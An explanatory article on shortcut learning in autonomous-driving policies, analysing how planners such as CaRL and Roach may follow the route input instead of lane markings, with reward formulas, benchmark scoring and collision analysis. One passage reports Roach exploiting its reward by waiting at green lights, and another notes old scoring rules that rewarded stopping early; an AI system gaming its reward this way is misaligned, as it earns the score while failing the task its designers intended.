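# Shortcut learning in driving policies: steering by the route input instead of the lane markings

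## What a driving policy is told about its route, and how its driving is scored

A driving policy, or planner, is a trained neural network that turns a description of the traffic scene into steering and speed, or into a path for the car to follow. It also needs a route signal, an input that shows where the trip should go. In many systems this signal also indicates the correct lane, so a policy can do well in training by following the signal and making little use of the road and its lane markings. This is shortcut learning, a common failure of neural networks. Most of the evidence about it in driving comes from one simulator, CARLA, and one research group in Tübingen.

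An end-to-end policy works from camera or lidar data, while a privileged planner receives the exact map and the exact position of every car from the simulator. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a benchmark that tests both kinds under the same rules, replaced the true scene description given to a privileged planner called PLUTO with features computed from camera images. PLUTO's score fell only from 64.74 to 61.37 out of 100, which suggests that exact knowledge can matter less than one might expect. Privileged planners are still useful for studying shortcuts, because when one ignores a lane marking, poor perception can't be the cause.

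### Copying an expert, or learning by trial and error

Imitation learning copies recorded driving. *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) describes its simplest form. An expert, either a person or a program, drives while a recorder stores what the expert observes, o, and does, a, at each moment. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of a network f to minimise the sum of L(f(o; θ), a) over all the recorded pairs, where L measures how far the network's output is from the expert's action. In CARLA, the expert is usually a rule-based program with privileged access to the simulator.

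Because the recordings show only good driving, a small steering error puts the car somewhere the expert never went. The policy's next output is then worse, and the errors build up until the car leaves the road. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by disturbing the expert's controls for one second in every eight and keeping the recoveries as training examples.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy drives, collects a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The main example here is CaRL, a privileged planner that Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained on 300 million simulated time steps. Its reward at time step t is

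r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car covered during that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks for lesser faults, such as speeding or straying from the centre of a lane. T is a penalty of 1 for a collision or a red light, and zero otherwise. Major faults also end the drive, which cuts off all further reward.

Testing is also split between recordings and live driving. An open-loop test replays recorded drives and measures how closely the policy's plan matches what the expert did. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, call the closed loop the more faithful measure. Closed-loop tests are mostly run in simulators for safety.

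### The scene from above, channel by channel

Many planners receive the scene as a bird's-eye-view (BEV) image, a top-down picture centred on or near the car. The image is a stack of channels, each a grid of pixels that shows one kind of thing. CaRL's image has ten channels of 256 by 256 pixels at two pixels per metre, and covers 78 m ahead of the car, 50 m behind and 64 m to either side.

The first channel marks the road surface. The second is the route mask, which shows the planned route lane by lane. CARLA computes this route before the drive begins, using A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network. The network here is made up of the map's lanes, so the route specifies where to turn, which lane to use on each stretch, and where to change lanes. The third channel shows the lane markings.

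A policy can use these three channels to find a lane in two ways. It can look for the strip of road between two markings or the strip that the route mask fills in. On a normal training drive, both methods give much the same answer.

Vehicles and pedestrians have one channel each, where they appear as boxes whose pixel values encode their speed. The vehicle channel also shows open doors, blinkers, brake lights and emergency lights, and a forecast of where each car will be if it keeps its present speed. The remaining five channels show traffic lights, stop signs, speed signs, static objects and shoulder lanes. Besides the image, CaRL receives a few numbers, including its last steering, throttle and brake commands, its speed and the speed limit.

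Other planners divide the scene differently but keep the same basic arrangement. One of the *Bench2Drive-Plan* baselines has 38 channels: three for the road, the route and the lane geometry, and 35 for seven kinds of object or signal at five moments each. Another version combines the scene into a single colour picture, with the road in dark grey, the route in light grey and the lane geometry in magenta. With the same type of network and the same training objective, the colour picture scored 51.10 and the 38 channels 41.30, so how the scene is drawn matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues had also used a colour picture, with the route as a thick blue line that turned purple at a red light, so their policy needed the route line even to stop at red lights.

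### Why the policy needs a route signal

The scene at an intersection does not determine which way to go, because left, right and straight ahead may all be legal, safe and equally well marked.

Imitation learning needs the route for a mathematical reason as well as a practical one. Suppose half the recordings at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, from scenes that look identical. If training minimises the squared distance to the recorded path, the best prediction without the route is the average of the two paths, which runs straight ahead off the end of the road. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this averaging problem, but a policy rewarded only for progress along a route it isn't given has to guess at every junction.

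So every serious system supplies some kind of route signal. The four kinds that matter here differ greatly in how much they reveal about the correct lane.

Wherever the **route mask** appears, it shows the exact lane that the A* search picked, including where the route changes lanes. A policy that kept the car on the mask would not need lane markings, and Jaeger and colleagues suspect that theirs learned to do roughly that.

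A **target point** is a single map location on the route. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023), target points in CARLA usually lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart on average and up to 50 m apart. Each point shows the correct lane at one spot, and the policy has to find its own way between points. Even with points this far apart, imitation policies can learn to steer straight at the next one. These distances vary between setups. In the training data that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, the target point was a median of 4.94 m ahead of the car. Under CARLA's official rules, successive points may be hundreds of metres apart, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* advises: "Do not rely on these as your principal mechanism to navigate the environment."

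A **navigation command** is a discrete instruction. CARLA has six: turn left, turn right, or go straight at the intersection; follow the lane; and change one lane to the left or right. A command specifies which way to go at a junction but contains no geometry, so the policy has to find the lane itself. The lane-change commands are a partial exception, because they indicate that the route has moved one lane over.

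In CARLA, target points and commands come from the same route line. The software expands the route into a dense line with a point roughly every metre and attaches a command to each point. At every time step, it picks one position on this line and supplies the coordinates and command found there. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that anything that shifts the chosen position therefore shifts both signals.

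The **roadblock** comes from a different simulator, nuPlan. It is a stretch of road covering all the parallel lanes in one direction, and a route is a chain of roadblocks. When the route is drawn into a BEV image, it shows which streets to take and where their edges are. It doesn't show which lane to use on a road with three lanes each way, but if there is only one lane each way, it shows the lane just as the mask does.

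### Shortcut learning

The idea of shortcut learning is older than its application to driving. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows in pastures but misses them on beaches. Cows nearly always stood on grass in the training photographs, so the network could usually identify them by the grass.

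Under this definition, a shortcut passes tests drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ in some systematic way, where the rule the designers intended still works. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their corners. When the shapes changed places, its accuracy dropped to chance.

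Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, so they gave no indication of which rule the designers wanted. It would be odd to call the result a malfunction. The shortcut required only an input that happened to predict the right answer and a network that could easily use it. How easily a network can use such an input depends on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the picture, could not have learned this particular shortcut. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the stars would still have been in the same corners.

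A well-documented case of shortcut learning in driving involves the speed input rather than the route. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested VAD, a camera-based policy that also receives the car's speed, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded real-world drives. VAD's planned positions over the next three seconds differed from the human driver's by 0.37 m on average. When the researchers replaced every camera image with a blank, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but the error rose only to 0.46 m. When they restored the cameras and set the speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 m.

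The second number is weaker evidence than it looks, because any sensible planner will plan a different position three seconds ahead if it believes the car is standing still. The result with blank cameras is stronger evidence. It is understandable given that 73.9% of the nuScenes data show a car going straight, where carrying on at the present speed is nearly always right. The policy still made some use of the cameras, since the share of its plans that crossed a kerb rose from 2.47% to 3.71% without them. The test was also open-loop, so the plans made without cameras never affected where the car went next.

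A route mask offers a policy a shortcut for steering, much as speed offered one here, because the mask is simple to read and nearly always right in training.

### The simulators and the benchmarks

CARLA is an open-source 3D simulator in which traffic reacts to the policy's car at every step. Its maps are numbered towns, and its drives can be any length, with staged hazards such as a car running a red light. nuPlan is lighter and closer to ordinary traffic. It builds 15-second, two-dimensional simulations from recordings of real streets. The surrounding cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. nuPlan's closed-loop score, from 0 to 100, averages progress, safety margins, speed-limit compliance and comfort, but drops to zero after a serious fault such as a collision.

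Most of the numbers come from two CARLA benchmarks, Longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes in Towns 1 to 6. Each route is one to two kilometres long and has between 5 and 21 staged hazards of seven types. Background traffic reaches 80 km/h, two to three times as fast as in the first version. Jaeger and colleagues created this version for their work on CaRL. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around a single traffic scenario, with five routes for each of 44 scenario types. It has become the default closed-loop test for end-to-end driving. Newer projects such as *CLEAR* (2026), which trains end-to-end policies by reinforcement learning, list both benchmarks among their tests.

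Scores on Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 are not on the same scale, even where the formula is nearly the same. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same training recipe scored 83.56 on Bench2Drive and 22.51 on Longest6 v2. Part of the gap comes from the harder traffic in Longest6 v2, and another part arises because penalties multiply over the length of a route.

Scores also depend heavily on chance. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an older reinforcement learning planner, five times with its original settings, it averaged 22 on Longest6 v2, with a standard deviation of 14. A gap of a few points between two policies may mean nothing unless researchers trained each one several times.

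### Route completion, driving score and route deviation

Route completion (RC) is the percentage of the route that the car drives. The driving score (DS) multiplies it by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Under the rules of CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0, which both the CaRL and the LEAD experiments use, each infraction multiplies the factor by a fixed number:

| Infraction | Factor |
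|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

Other penalties include a factor of 0.70 for taking more than four minutes to get past a blocked scenario, and a penalty for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Bench2Drive leaves the slow-driving penalty out of its driving score and reports speed separately.

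If a policy finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light, its route completion is 100 and its penalty factor is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, so its driving score is 42. A second collision with a vehicle would lower the score to 25.2. The benchmark score is the average of the driving scores for all routes.

Under this scoring, the same rate of errors also lowers the score more on longer routes. A policy that always finishes and whose only fault is hitting vehicles at random, once per kilometre on average, would average about 94 points over 150 m and about 45 over two kilometres.

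Route deviation (Dev) ends the drive instead of applying a penalty factor. It occurs when the car strays more than 30 m from the assigned route, usually because it took a wrong turn, and route completion stays at whatever the car had reached. An otherwise flawless driver who takes a wrong turn 42% of the way along also scores 42, the same as the driver with the collision and the red light. So a change to the policy that prevents collisions but causes wrong turns can easily lower the driving score, and researchers often list Dev separately, as deviations per kilometre.

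A newer version of the rules computes the penalty differently. Under the old version, a policy could sometimes score higher by stopping partway along the route, because driving on risked more points than it could earn. The CARLA team considered this against the spirit of the contest and changed the formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the factor is 1 divided by (1 plus the sum of the penalties), and each infraction has a new value, such as 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. The example drive would now score 100 / 2.1, or about 47.6. Scores under the two versions can't be compared directly.

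Both versions keep the 30 m limit, which is far too wide to detect a wrong lane. The next lane is only about 3.5 m away, so 30 m spans about eight lanes. Roach's training rules were much stricter. They ended a drive once the car was 3.5 m from the lane that A* had picked, and Jaeger and colleagues observe that this left the policy no freedom to choose a lane for itself. Under the 30 m limit, a car could drive a whole route one lane to the side of the planned one and still record zero deviations, and no penalty in the list of infractions applies to using another lane in the same direction. Lane choice affects the driving score only through its consequences, such as a collision during a lane change or an exit that the car can no longer reach.

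## Why training favours the route mask over the lane markings

While developing CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues noticed that the policy stayed in the lane picked by the A* search most of the time, even though the reward allowed it to leave. It also changed lanes wherever the A* route did, which caused crashes on highways. They write that this is "likely" because the policy learned to ignore the lane markings and the road surface and to steer mostly by the route mask, but they report no direct test of this explanation.

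### What the reward pays for

CaRL's reward for each time step is r_t = RC_t × ∏p_t − T, where RC_t is progress along the route, ∏p_t scales it down for lesser faults, and T is a penalty for a collision or a red light. Progress over a whole route adds up to 100 points, so the total reward is limited, and a policy can earn it only by moving along the route. In training, the routes are 1 km long and the simulator runs at ten steps per second, so a car driving at 36 km/h covers one metre per step and earns 0.1 points.

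A drive ends early if the car collides with something, leaves the road, runs a red light, passes a stop sign without a full stop, strays more than 30 m from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The lost progress usually lowers the score far more than the penalty T does. A collision halfway along the route loses the car the remaining 50 points, and T subtracts only one more.

The product ∏p_t has five factors:

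| Fault | Factor p |
|---|---|
| Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Distance from the nearest lane centre | Falls from 1 on the centre line to 0 on a lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Collision forecast within the next second | 0.5 |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or turning | Loses 1/12 for each of six comfort limits exceeded |

The lane-centre penalty is meant to teach the policy what lane markings are for. Jaeger and colleagues found that without it the policy still learned to drive, but it used only the location of the road surface, and its driving looked unnatural. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the marking is 1.75 m from the centre. If a car is 0.5 m off centre, its reward for that step is multiplied by 1 − 0.5/1.75, or about 0.71, a loss of 29%. The penalty doesn't apply inside intersections.

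This penalty depends on the distance to the nearest lane centre, whether or not A* picked that lane. If a car drives exactly one lane to the side of its route, in a lane with the same direction of traffic, it is on a lane centre again, so the factor is 1 and the car earns the same reward as it would in the planned lane.

A policy can also avoid the penalty without using the markings. The A* route runs along lane centres, and the mask fills the lane around it, so a car in the middle of the mask is in the middle of a lane, on the correct side of the road, and close to its route. The policy still needs other channels to avoid cars and stop at red lights, but on an empty road the markings add almost nothing to what the mask provides. The exception is a lane change in the route, where the car has to cross a marking and loses some reward as it does so.

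### A toy example of two signals that agree

The following illustration is much simpler than CaRL's network. Suppose that a policy has only two inputs for steering. One is d_route, the sideways distance from the car to the middle of the route mask. The other is d_lane, the sideways distance to the nearest lane centre, worked out from the markings. The policy moves the car sideways by a weighted sum of the two:

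move = a × d_route + b × d_lane

If the car has drifted 0.4 m to the right, both inputs are 0.4 m to the left, which is also the correction needed. The weights a = 1 and b = 0 produce this correction, and so do 0 and 1, or 0.3 and 0.7. Whenever both inputs equal the same distance d, the formula reduces to (a + b) × d, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 gives the correct result, and more data of this kind can't distinguish between them.

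If the car is in the middle of its lane and the route is shifted one lane to the left, the distance to the route is 3.5 m and the distance to the nearest lane centre is zero, so the first move is 3.5 × a. The policy then measures both distances again and makes another correction. The table shows where the car ends up.

| Weight on route (a) | Weight on markings (b) | First move to the left | Final position | Lane-centre factor there |
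|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 m | Centre of its own lane | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 m | 0.35 m off centre | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.40 m | 1.40 m off centre | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.10 m | Centre of the next lane | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 m | Centre of the next lane | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.50 m | Centre of the next lane | 1.00 |

If the weight on the route is below one half, the car moves only partway towards the new lane, to where the pull towards the route and the pull back to the old lane cancel out. If the weight is above one half, the car crosses the marking. The new lane's centre is then the nearest one, so both terms pull the car towards it and the car completes the lane change.

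A policy with a weight of 0.6 on the route therefore finishes in the same place as one with a weight of 1. If CaRL follows its route from lane to lane, the route probably outweighs the markings when the two conflict, but CaRL may still be using the markings to some extent.

### Why the mask gets the larger weight

All these pairs of weights fit the training data equally well, but the training method favours some over others. Suppose gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and reduces the squared error in small steps. If the route signal reaches the policy k times as strongly as the marking signal, its weight grows k times as fast and multiplies an input k times as large, so the route's share of the steering ends up at k²/(k² + 1). This share is one half when the signals are equally strong and 0.8 when the route signal is twice as strong, which is well above the share at which the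 car follows the route into the next lane.

Real networks show a similar preference. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In datasets they built so that two features each predicted the correct class 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available feature. When the difference in availability was large enough, the networks preferred that feature even if it was less reliable. In an image test where the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, a standard image network likewise relied more on the circle when it took up more pixels.

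Hermann and colleagues also found that purely linear models had little of this bias, that a single hidden layer was enough to produce it, and that deeper networks had more. The toy policy is linear but still favours the stronger signal, because its two inputs agree perfectly in training. In Hermann and colleagues' datasets, the features sometimes disagreed, so a linear model had one best solution however strong each input was.

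They didn't study driving, but a route mask seems highly available by their definition. At CaRL's two pixels per metre, a lane is about seven pixels wide and the mask fills all of them, while a marking is a thin line along the edge. The mask also covers only one lane, whereas the marking channel shows every lane in view, so the network first has to work out which two lines the car is between. At intersections, the markings don't show where to go, so the policy has to learn to follow the mask there anyway. Applying the same rule everywhere is simpler than learning a second one for the road between intersections.

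The policy's own driving may then strengthen the preference. In the toy example, the two distances agree only while the car is in the masked lane, and in any other lane they differ by at least 3.5 m. A policy that follows the mask is rarely in the other lanes, so it gets little data from which to learn that the markings matter.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, use the term policy confounding for this effect, in which a policy's habits create a correlation in its own data and training then teaches the policy to rely on it. They demonstrated it in a small maze with two goals, one green and one purple. A signal at the start showed the agent which colour was correct, and the agent could remember the signal. After some training, the agent always took one path for green and another for purple. Its location then revealed the colour, so it no longer needed to remember the signal.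 When they added a patch of ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the correct goal.

The agent in the maze learned through PPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm that trained CaRL. PPO collects new data with the current policy, trains on them briefly, and then discards them, so a policy with a fixed habit soon trains almost entirely on data that the habit produced. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same effect, points out that an imitating agent, by contrast, doesn't help create the misleading correlation, because it learns from a fixed record of someone else's driving. Suau and colleagues didn't test a driving policy, so this mechanism is plausible for CaRL, but there is no direct evidence for it.

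### A reward that enforces the lane, or an input that makes it easy

A policy may keep to the A* lane because the reward enforces it, or because the input makes the lane easy to follow. Earlier planners had both causes. Roach's training ended the drive if the car moved one lane away from the route. Think2Drive, another reinforcement learning planner, penalized distance from the route instead. In Jaeger and colleagues' rebuilt version, the penalty at each step was twice the distance in metres, divided by 8. Driving one lane over would incur a penalty of 0.875 per step, nearly cancelling the maximum reward of 1 per step for driving at the target speed. Such a reward favours staying in the planned lane whatever the policy's input looks like.

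CaRL's reward contains neither rule, so the input is the main suspected cause. An experiment with a walking robot supports the idea that an input alone can have this effect. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (Haro, Richter and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation to reach a goal using a depth camera and a suggested path of 15 points. The basic reward covered reaching the goal, moving smoothly and staying safe, but not following the path.

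They then tested the policies with poor paths, which were 1.25 to 3.33 times as long as necessary and had points displaced by up to 2 m. A policy trained only on optimal paths followed the poor ones rigidly. On the longest trips, where the goal was 60 to 70 m away by the best path, it succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 54% for a policy trained with the same reward on paths with detours and displaced points.

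Some policies also received a bonus for skipping part of the path. When training included detours but no displaced points, policies with the bonus succeeded on only 18% of the longest trips. When training included both flaws, the bonus raised the success rate from 54% to 70%. The bonus therefore made a difference, but in these tests it mattered less than whether the policy had trained on unreliable paths.

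CaRL's training routes were reliable in that they always ran along lane centres, but they weren't efficient, because the program that generated them changed lanes at random, with a probability of 10% outside intersections. If a car following such a change moves over steadily across 50 m, the lane-centre factor averages about one half, so the policy loses the reward for 25 m of progress, or 2.5 of the 100 points. The lane-centre factor therefore slightly discouraged the lane changes that the policy went on to make.

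The input may not be the whole explanation, because a policy might have good reason to keep to the A* lane even though the reward never enforces it. The lane a car is in can determine which turns it can take later, and the next turn may lie beyond the edge of the image. Following every lane change on the mask is a way to be in the right lane with little loss of points. A missed exit halfway along the route could lose 50 points, against 2.5 for a lane change that turns out to be unnecessary.

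This objection probably explains only part of the behaviour. CaRL's training discounts future reward by 1% per step, so a loss 30 seconds away counts for about a twentieth of its full value. The need to reach an exit is a reason to change lanes at some point before it, but not to change exactly where the route does even when another car is in the way. A policy that maximised CaRL's reward would wait for a gap, because a collision ends the drive.

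### How strong the evidence is

Jaeger and colleagues built and watched the policy, so their basic observation is probably right. But they report only that it happened "most of the time". They don't measure what share of the distance on multi-lane roads the car spent in the A* lane, or compare it with the share for a policy that had no lane-level route to follow.

A reported sign of the shortcut is that these policies record 0.0 route deviations, as do imitation policies with a similar bias. However, this metric measures turns rather than the lane choices at issue, because its 30 m limit is too wide to register a change of lane. A policy that used the mask only at intersections and chose its lanes sensibly everywhere else could also score zero. The perfect record is still some evidence of the shortcut, because a policy that chose its own lanes would probably miss an exit now and then.

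Evidence from outside Tübingen has a similar limit. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* (2026) tested imitation policies on BEV images that another network had predicted, including the route channel. Two of the policies missed the same left turn. For one of them, the overlap between the predicted and the true route was only 0.156 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The paper names poor route predictions at such places as a main reason drives ended early. These policies clearly depended on the route channel, but any policy has to at an intersection, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a straight road with several lanes.

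To show that CaRL's policy ignored the markings, researchers would need to change one input and leave the others alone. For example, they could blank out the marking channel, or shift the mask by one lane and see whether the car follows. Jaeger and colleagues report neither of these tests, nor an attribution test, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision.

Attribution alone might not have shown which input the policy relied on. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained with PPO to play the video game Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is nearly as good a guide as the ball itself. The agent reached the maximum score, and a map of what influenced its choices suggested that it understood it had to return the ball. When the opponent was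 hidden, the agent moved the wrong way and missed, because it had been using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was.

The same Tübingen group later ran tests of this kind on an imitation planner, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025). They placed the car behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic that made it unsafe to pass, and then rotated the car in steps. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. In the training data, the expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so the policy had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go. Because the researchers changed only the angle, they could identify the cause with some confidence.

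The best evidence for the mask explanation is that the policy learned to choose its own lane when Jaeger and colleagues drew the route only inside intersections. The lane markings were therefore already usable, and a policy could learn to drive by them under a reward that left the choice of lane open. This fits the idea that the mask had been easier to use. It doesn't prove that the earlier policy ignored the markings altogether, since no policy can follow a planned lane that it isn't shown.

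## Collisions when lane changes are fixed in advance

A policy that steers by the route mask changes lanes wherever the route does. The route was fixed before there was any traffic, so nearby vehicles may make it unsafe to change lanes at that point.

### How lane changes get into the route

Release 0.9.5 of the CARLA simulator (2019) added lane-change connections to the route planner, so that a route could cross from one lane to the next. In the same release, CARLA's basic built-in drivers began to change lanes where the planned route did.

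The A* route search assumes that a car can always make the lane change. It can't take other cars into account because CARLA's benchmark software creates them, along with the staged hazards, only after loading the town and computing the route. For CaRL's training, Jaeger and colleagues computed the routes even earlier, once for all their experiments, and stored them on disk, so each lane change stayed at the same spot whatever the traffic.

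The program that generated the routes added many of these lane changes at random, so a car might have to move left even when no turn or exit required it.

### Roach and its reward

Roach is the reinforcement learning planner on which Jaeger and colleagues built CaRL. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues trained it in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) as a teacher that drives with privileged information and that camera-based policies learn to imitate. The training used the PPO algorithm and 10 million simulated steps in six CARLA towns. The car followed an A* route to a random destination and received a new destination when it arrived, so a drive ended only when something went wrong.

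At each step, Roach's reward is the sum of these terms, with speeds in metres per second:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 minus one sixth of the difference between actual and desired speed |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of the route |
| Heading | Minus the angle between the car and the route, in radians |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering command changed by more than 0.01 |
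| End of the drive | −1 minus the car's speed for a collision, red light or stop sign; −1 for leaving the route or standing still for 90 seconds |

Roach's reward compares the car's state with a desired state computed by rules, whereas CaRL's reward is based on progress and does not prescribe a lane. On a clear road, Roach's desired speed is 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. It falls towards zero as the car approaches an obstacle.

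The obstacle detector comes from CARLA's rule-based Autopilot and covers only a sector in front of the car. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that it introduced errors. On multi-lane freeways, Roach slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the detector had counted such cars as obstacles during training. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, because the sector didn't cover vehicles and pedestrians on the right. Cars approaching from behind are also outside the sector, so they never lower the desired speed, and the speed term doesn't reward Roach for letting them pass.

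The position term reinforces the rule that ends a training drive once the car is more than 3.5 m, or about one lane, from the route. If the route moves one lane to the left and the car stays where it is, the position term falls to −1.75 per step, which outweighs the maximum speed reward of 1. Any further drift to the right ends the drive.

### From the planned spot to the crash

Suppose Roach is in the right lane of a highway and its route switches to the left lane just ahead. When Roach gets there, another car is coming up fast in the left lane. A human driver would stay in the right lane and move over later. Roach learned to drive under a rule that forbids this, so it can either stop and wait or move over anyway.

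If the car stops, it blocks its own lane. Jaeger and colleagues call this a dangerous policy that disrupts traffic and may lead to rear-end collisions. A car at 80 km/h needs about 31 m to stop, even if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

When a driving policy changes lanes at a point fixed in advance, another car may hit its vehicle. Jaeger and colleagues report this as a frequent failure of Roach and give an example in which Roach changes lanes at the planned spot and another car hits it from behind.

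A rough calculation shows that the reward can favour taking this risk, even though a collision ends the drive. Roach's training discounts future reward by 1% per step, so driving perfectly forever is worth at most 1/0.01 = 100 points. If the car first waits for five seconds on a road that the detector classifies as clear, it earns nothing for 50 steps, and the total falls to 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60. If it moves over at once, it gets 100 points if the lane change succeeds and −7 if it crashes at 6 m/s. Moving over at once then has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below 37%, or below 17% if the wait would be only two seconds.

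These figures leave out the time needed to brake and accelerate, and real driving earns less than the maximum reward. But they suggest that a policy could be well optimised for it and still take risks that a sensible driver would not accept.

Another part of the training may have made the problem worse. After a collision, Zhang and colleagues' method trained the policy to brake more in situations like those in the last ten seconds before the crash, but didn't adjust the steering. Braking helps if the car slows down before it leaves its lane, but once the car has moved over, braking only makes the car behind close in faster.

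The 3.5 m rule applied only in training. On Longest6 v2 the limit is 30 m, so Roach could stay in its lane, let the other car pass and change lanes later without breaking any rule. But it could never practise this in training, because the drive would have ended.

### How often Roach crashes

Jaeger and colleagues compared their retrained Roach with four other privileged planners on Longest6 v2. PDM-Lite is a rule-based planner, and PlanT learned by imitating it.

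| Planner | Type | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions | Slow-driving faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rules | 73 | 100 | 0.18 | 7.67 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82 | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 | 96 | 0.43 | 3.18 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77 | 2.42 | 7.12 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39 | 2.55 | 18.05 |

Jaeger and colleagues don't state a unit for the collision figures. CARLA researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, usually count collisions per kilometre, so these figures are probably per kilometre too. If so, Roach would collide with another vehicle about every 400 m.

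Jaeger and colleagues don't break these collisions down by cause, so it isn't clear how many happened during planned lane changes. Roach also has other faults. Early in training, for example, it learned to wait at green lights. A car standing at a red light gets the full speed reward without any risk, so the policy did better by staying there through the green until the light turned red again. Many of the trained policies eventually stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

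Roach did much better in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. On routes from an earlier CARLA benchmark, it had a driving score of 82 and 0.12 vehicle collisions per kilometre, about a twentieth of the later figure. The 3.5 m rule and the image size were the same in both sets of tests, so fixed lane changes don't cause frequent crashes in all conditions. The main differences were that the earlier tests had no staged hazards and that the other cars in them were much slower. Either difference could account for much of the increase in collisions.

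### How far Roach can see behind it

Fast traffic is a particular problem for Roach because its bird's-eye-view image shows just 30 m ahead of the car, 19 m to either side and only 8 m behind. Jaeger and colleagues found that many infractions happened because fast cars appeared in this image too late.

If Roach is driving at its top speed of 6 m/s and a car approaches from behind at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the gap shrinks by 16.2 m every second. Roach sees only 8 m behind it, so the car is visible for about half a second before it draws level. With CaRL's 50 m rear view, the car would be visible for about three seconds.

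| Speed of the policy's car | Time visible with 8 m of rear view | Time visible with 50 m of rear view |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.4 s | 2.3 s |
| 6 m/s (22 km/h) | 0.5 s | 3.1 s |
| 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 1.0 s | 6.0 s |

Half a second is a slight overestimate, because the 8 m are measured from the middle of Roach's car rather than from its rear bumper. Half a second is also too short for Roach to estimate the other car's speed. Roach's image shows other vehicles at four moments: now, and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ago. Estimating speed requires the car's position at two of these moments, but a car closing at 16.2 m/s enters the image and draws level between one moment and the next.

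The lane can therefore be unsafe even when the image is empty. If a lane change takes three seconds, a car that starts 49 m behind will have caught up by the end of it. Even if the other driver brakes at 8 m/s², the car will gain about 16 m on Roach before it slows to the same speed. A car just beyond the edge of Roach's view is too close to avoid a crash by braking, even if its driver reacts instantly.

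Stopping to wait doesn't solve this problem. As the table shows, a stationary car has even less warning of traffic from behind, so Roach can't tell when a gap is large enough to pull into.

The narrow view and the fixed lane change each contribute to these crashes. With a wider view but the same fixed route, a policy could see the other car in time, but it would still have to stop on the highway to let that car pass. If the policy could choose where to change lanes but still saw only 8 m behind, it could wait, but it couldn't tell when changing lanes was safer. Roach's low speed adds to the danger because traffic behind it closes in faster. It is hard to say how much each factor contributes, since Jaeger and colleagues changed the view and the route together when they redesigned the input.

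### Rule-based planners have the same limitation

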